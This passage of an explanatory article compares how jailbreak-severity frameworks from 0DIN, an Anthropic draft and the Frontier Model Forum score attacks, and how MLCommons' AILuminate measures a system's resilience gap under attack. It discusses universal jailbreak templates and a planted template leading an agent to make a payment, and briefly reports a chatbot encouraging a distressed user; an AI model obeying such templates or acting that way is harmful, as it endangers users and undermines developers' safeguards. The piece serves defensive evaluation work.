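Capability gain and scope measure severity, while deployment and discovery measure likelihood. The framework adds the two results to get a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Tom's Hardware doesn't give the exact rule, but an example shows why a plain sum would not be enough. Suppose one jailbreak scores 0 for gain and 3 on everything else, and another scores 3 for gain and 0 on everything else. Their sums are 9 and 3 out of 12, so the jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new would look three times as serious. A ceiling would keep the first jailbreak's rating near the bottom of the scale, and a floor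 would keep the second's from falling that low.

The Forum expects developers to deal with even a jailbreak that has a gain of zero, through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings. For example, a jailbreak might help someone flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Attackers can already buy that service or use a model with fewer safeguards, so the jailbreak scores above zero only if it lets them carry out the attack better than they already could.

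The lowest and highest scores for the gain component seem to use different baselines. A score of 0 is relative to other tools, while a score of 3 is relative to a model with no safeguards. A template that completely unlocks a weak model could fit both scores. The Forum presumably intends a 0 in that case, but this should be explicit in the final version.

Capability scope may also do little to separate strong templates from weak ones, because a slot template can by design take any payload and two unrelated tasks are enough for the top score. FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak is much stricter, requiring an attack success rate above 75% in a domain. Cost estimates like those of Timm and colleagues could help in rating ease of discovery, because they estimate what it costs to find a template that nobody has published.

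Tom's Hardware notes how closely the framework resembles Anthropic's draft, though nobody has confirmed that Anthropic helped to write it. Side by side, the two cyber scales differ from 0DIN's score mainly in what they leave out:

| | 0DIN | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach across tasks | 30% of the score | Breadth | Capability scope |
| Reach across models | 40% of the score | No axis | No component |
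| Gain over existing tools | Not scored | Zero ends the scoring | Limits the rating |
| Ease of use | Not scored | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment |
| Ease of finding it | Not scored | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

Neither cyber scale raises a rating for model transfer, and in some cases transfer might even lower it. Suppose a template works equally well on ten comparable models. Each developer could argue that its own model adds little, because an attacker could use the other nine. If all ten did so, they would give a low rating to a template that they could stop together. To avoid this, the baseline would have to leave out other models that the same template has jailbroken.

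### AILuminate rates the system instead

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark works the other way round. It applies a range of attacks to each AI system and rates the system, not the attack. MLCommons grades the replies by the same rules as in its ordinary safety test and calls the difference between the two results the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safety score without attacks − safety score under attack

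MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which covers text prompts, reports that all 39 models it tested scored worse under attack than in the ordinary test. That was not guaranteed, since some templates make a model refuse more often. But the count doesn't show how much worse they scored. The benchmark also doesn't name the models, so a buyer can't use the results to choose between products.

The gap between a system's scores with and without an attack is useful only alongside both scores, because an unsafe system can have a small gap. If one system's score falls from 95% to 80% under attack and another's falls from 70% to 65%, the second has the smaller gap but is still less safe.

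An average over many attacks can also hide a single strong template. Suppose a system scores 100% for safety in the ordinary test, and testers then try 20 templates on it. If one template works every time and the other 19 never do, the score under attack is 95% and the resilience gap is only five points, even though anyone with the right template can get an answer to any request. A severity scale would pick out that template, whereas the resilience gap mostly measures how well the system withstands the whole collection.

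The choice of attacks therefore matters a great deal. In February, MLCommons (2026) published a method for choosing them in future versions, but no new scores. The method assigns each attack to exactly one category based on how it works, so that different testers can build comparable sets. It also calls for several variants of each attack and a separate check of the judge on each family, because a judge can be accurate on average and still get one family wrong. Composite templates will be hard to place in this scheme because they combine techniques from several categories.

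### A template with wide reach and little gain

In a hypothetical comparison, one template works on all ten models tested, from five vendors, and on all three subjects. It is public, and a novice can paste it into a chat window. Its answers have 80% fidelity but contain nothing a search engine or a free tool wouldn't provide. A second template works on one model and one subject, and its author has kept it confidential. Its answers have the same fidelity but give experts something they could not get elsewhere.

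| | Wide reach, no gain | Narrow reach, large gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0DIN | 9.40 | 3.05 |
| Anthropic's draft | CJS-0 | Depends on the sum, and reviewers can raise it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Held down by the ceiling | Held up by the floor |

The cyber scales would apply only if the answers concerned hacking. AILuminate would give neither template a rating. If testers added both to its set of attacks, the first would lower the scores of all ten systems, and the second would lower the score of only one.

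The cyber scales are more useful to a developer deciding what to fix immediately, since the first template gives attackers nothing new. 0DIN's score is a better measure of how much of the industry's safety training a technique defeats.

Under Anthropic's draft, the result for the first template could change a great deal if its capability gain were small instead of zero. A score of 1 for gain would restart the scoring, and the template would then get high marks for breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. Under the Forum's framework, the ceiling should still keep the rating low. It can be hard for reviewers to agree on whether there is a slight gain or none, as the argument over Fable 5 shows.

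A low rating for a template with wide reach may also become outdated. Capability gain depends on the template, the payload and the model, and an attacker can change the payload or wait for a better model. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the gain disappears as scanners improve. It could also grow if the template still worked on a new model that could do far more than existing tools. Developers should therefore rate wide-reaching templates again with each model release.

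Some harms don't depend on capability gain. When a chatbot encourages a user in distress, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the 23-model study, the harm comes from the reply itself and would be no smaller if the same words were available elsewhere. Both cyber scales exclude such cases by design, so a developer would need a different scale to rate them.

The cyber scales also have no separate axis for what a model is connected to. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access or an automated action, and not on the jailbreak technique alone. If a planted template gets an agent to make a payment, the incident is serious because the agent has access to the bank account, even though the attacker has learned nothing new.
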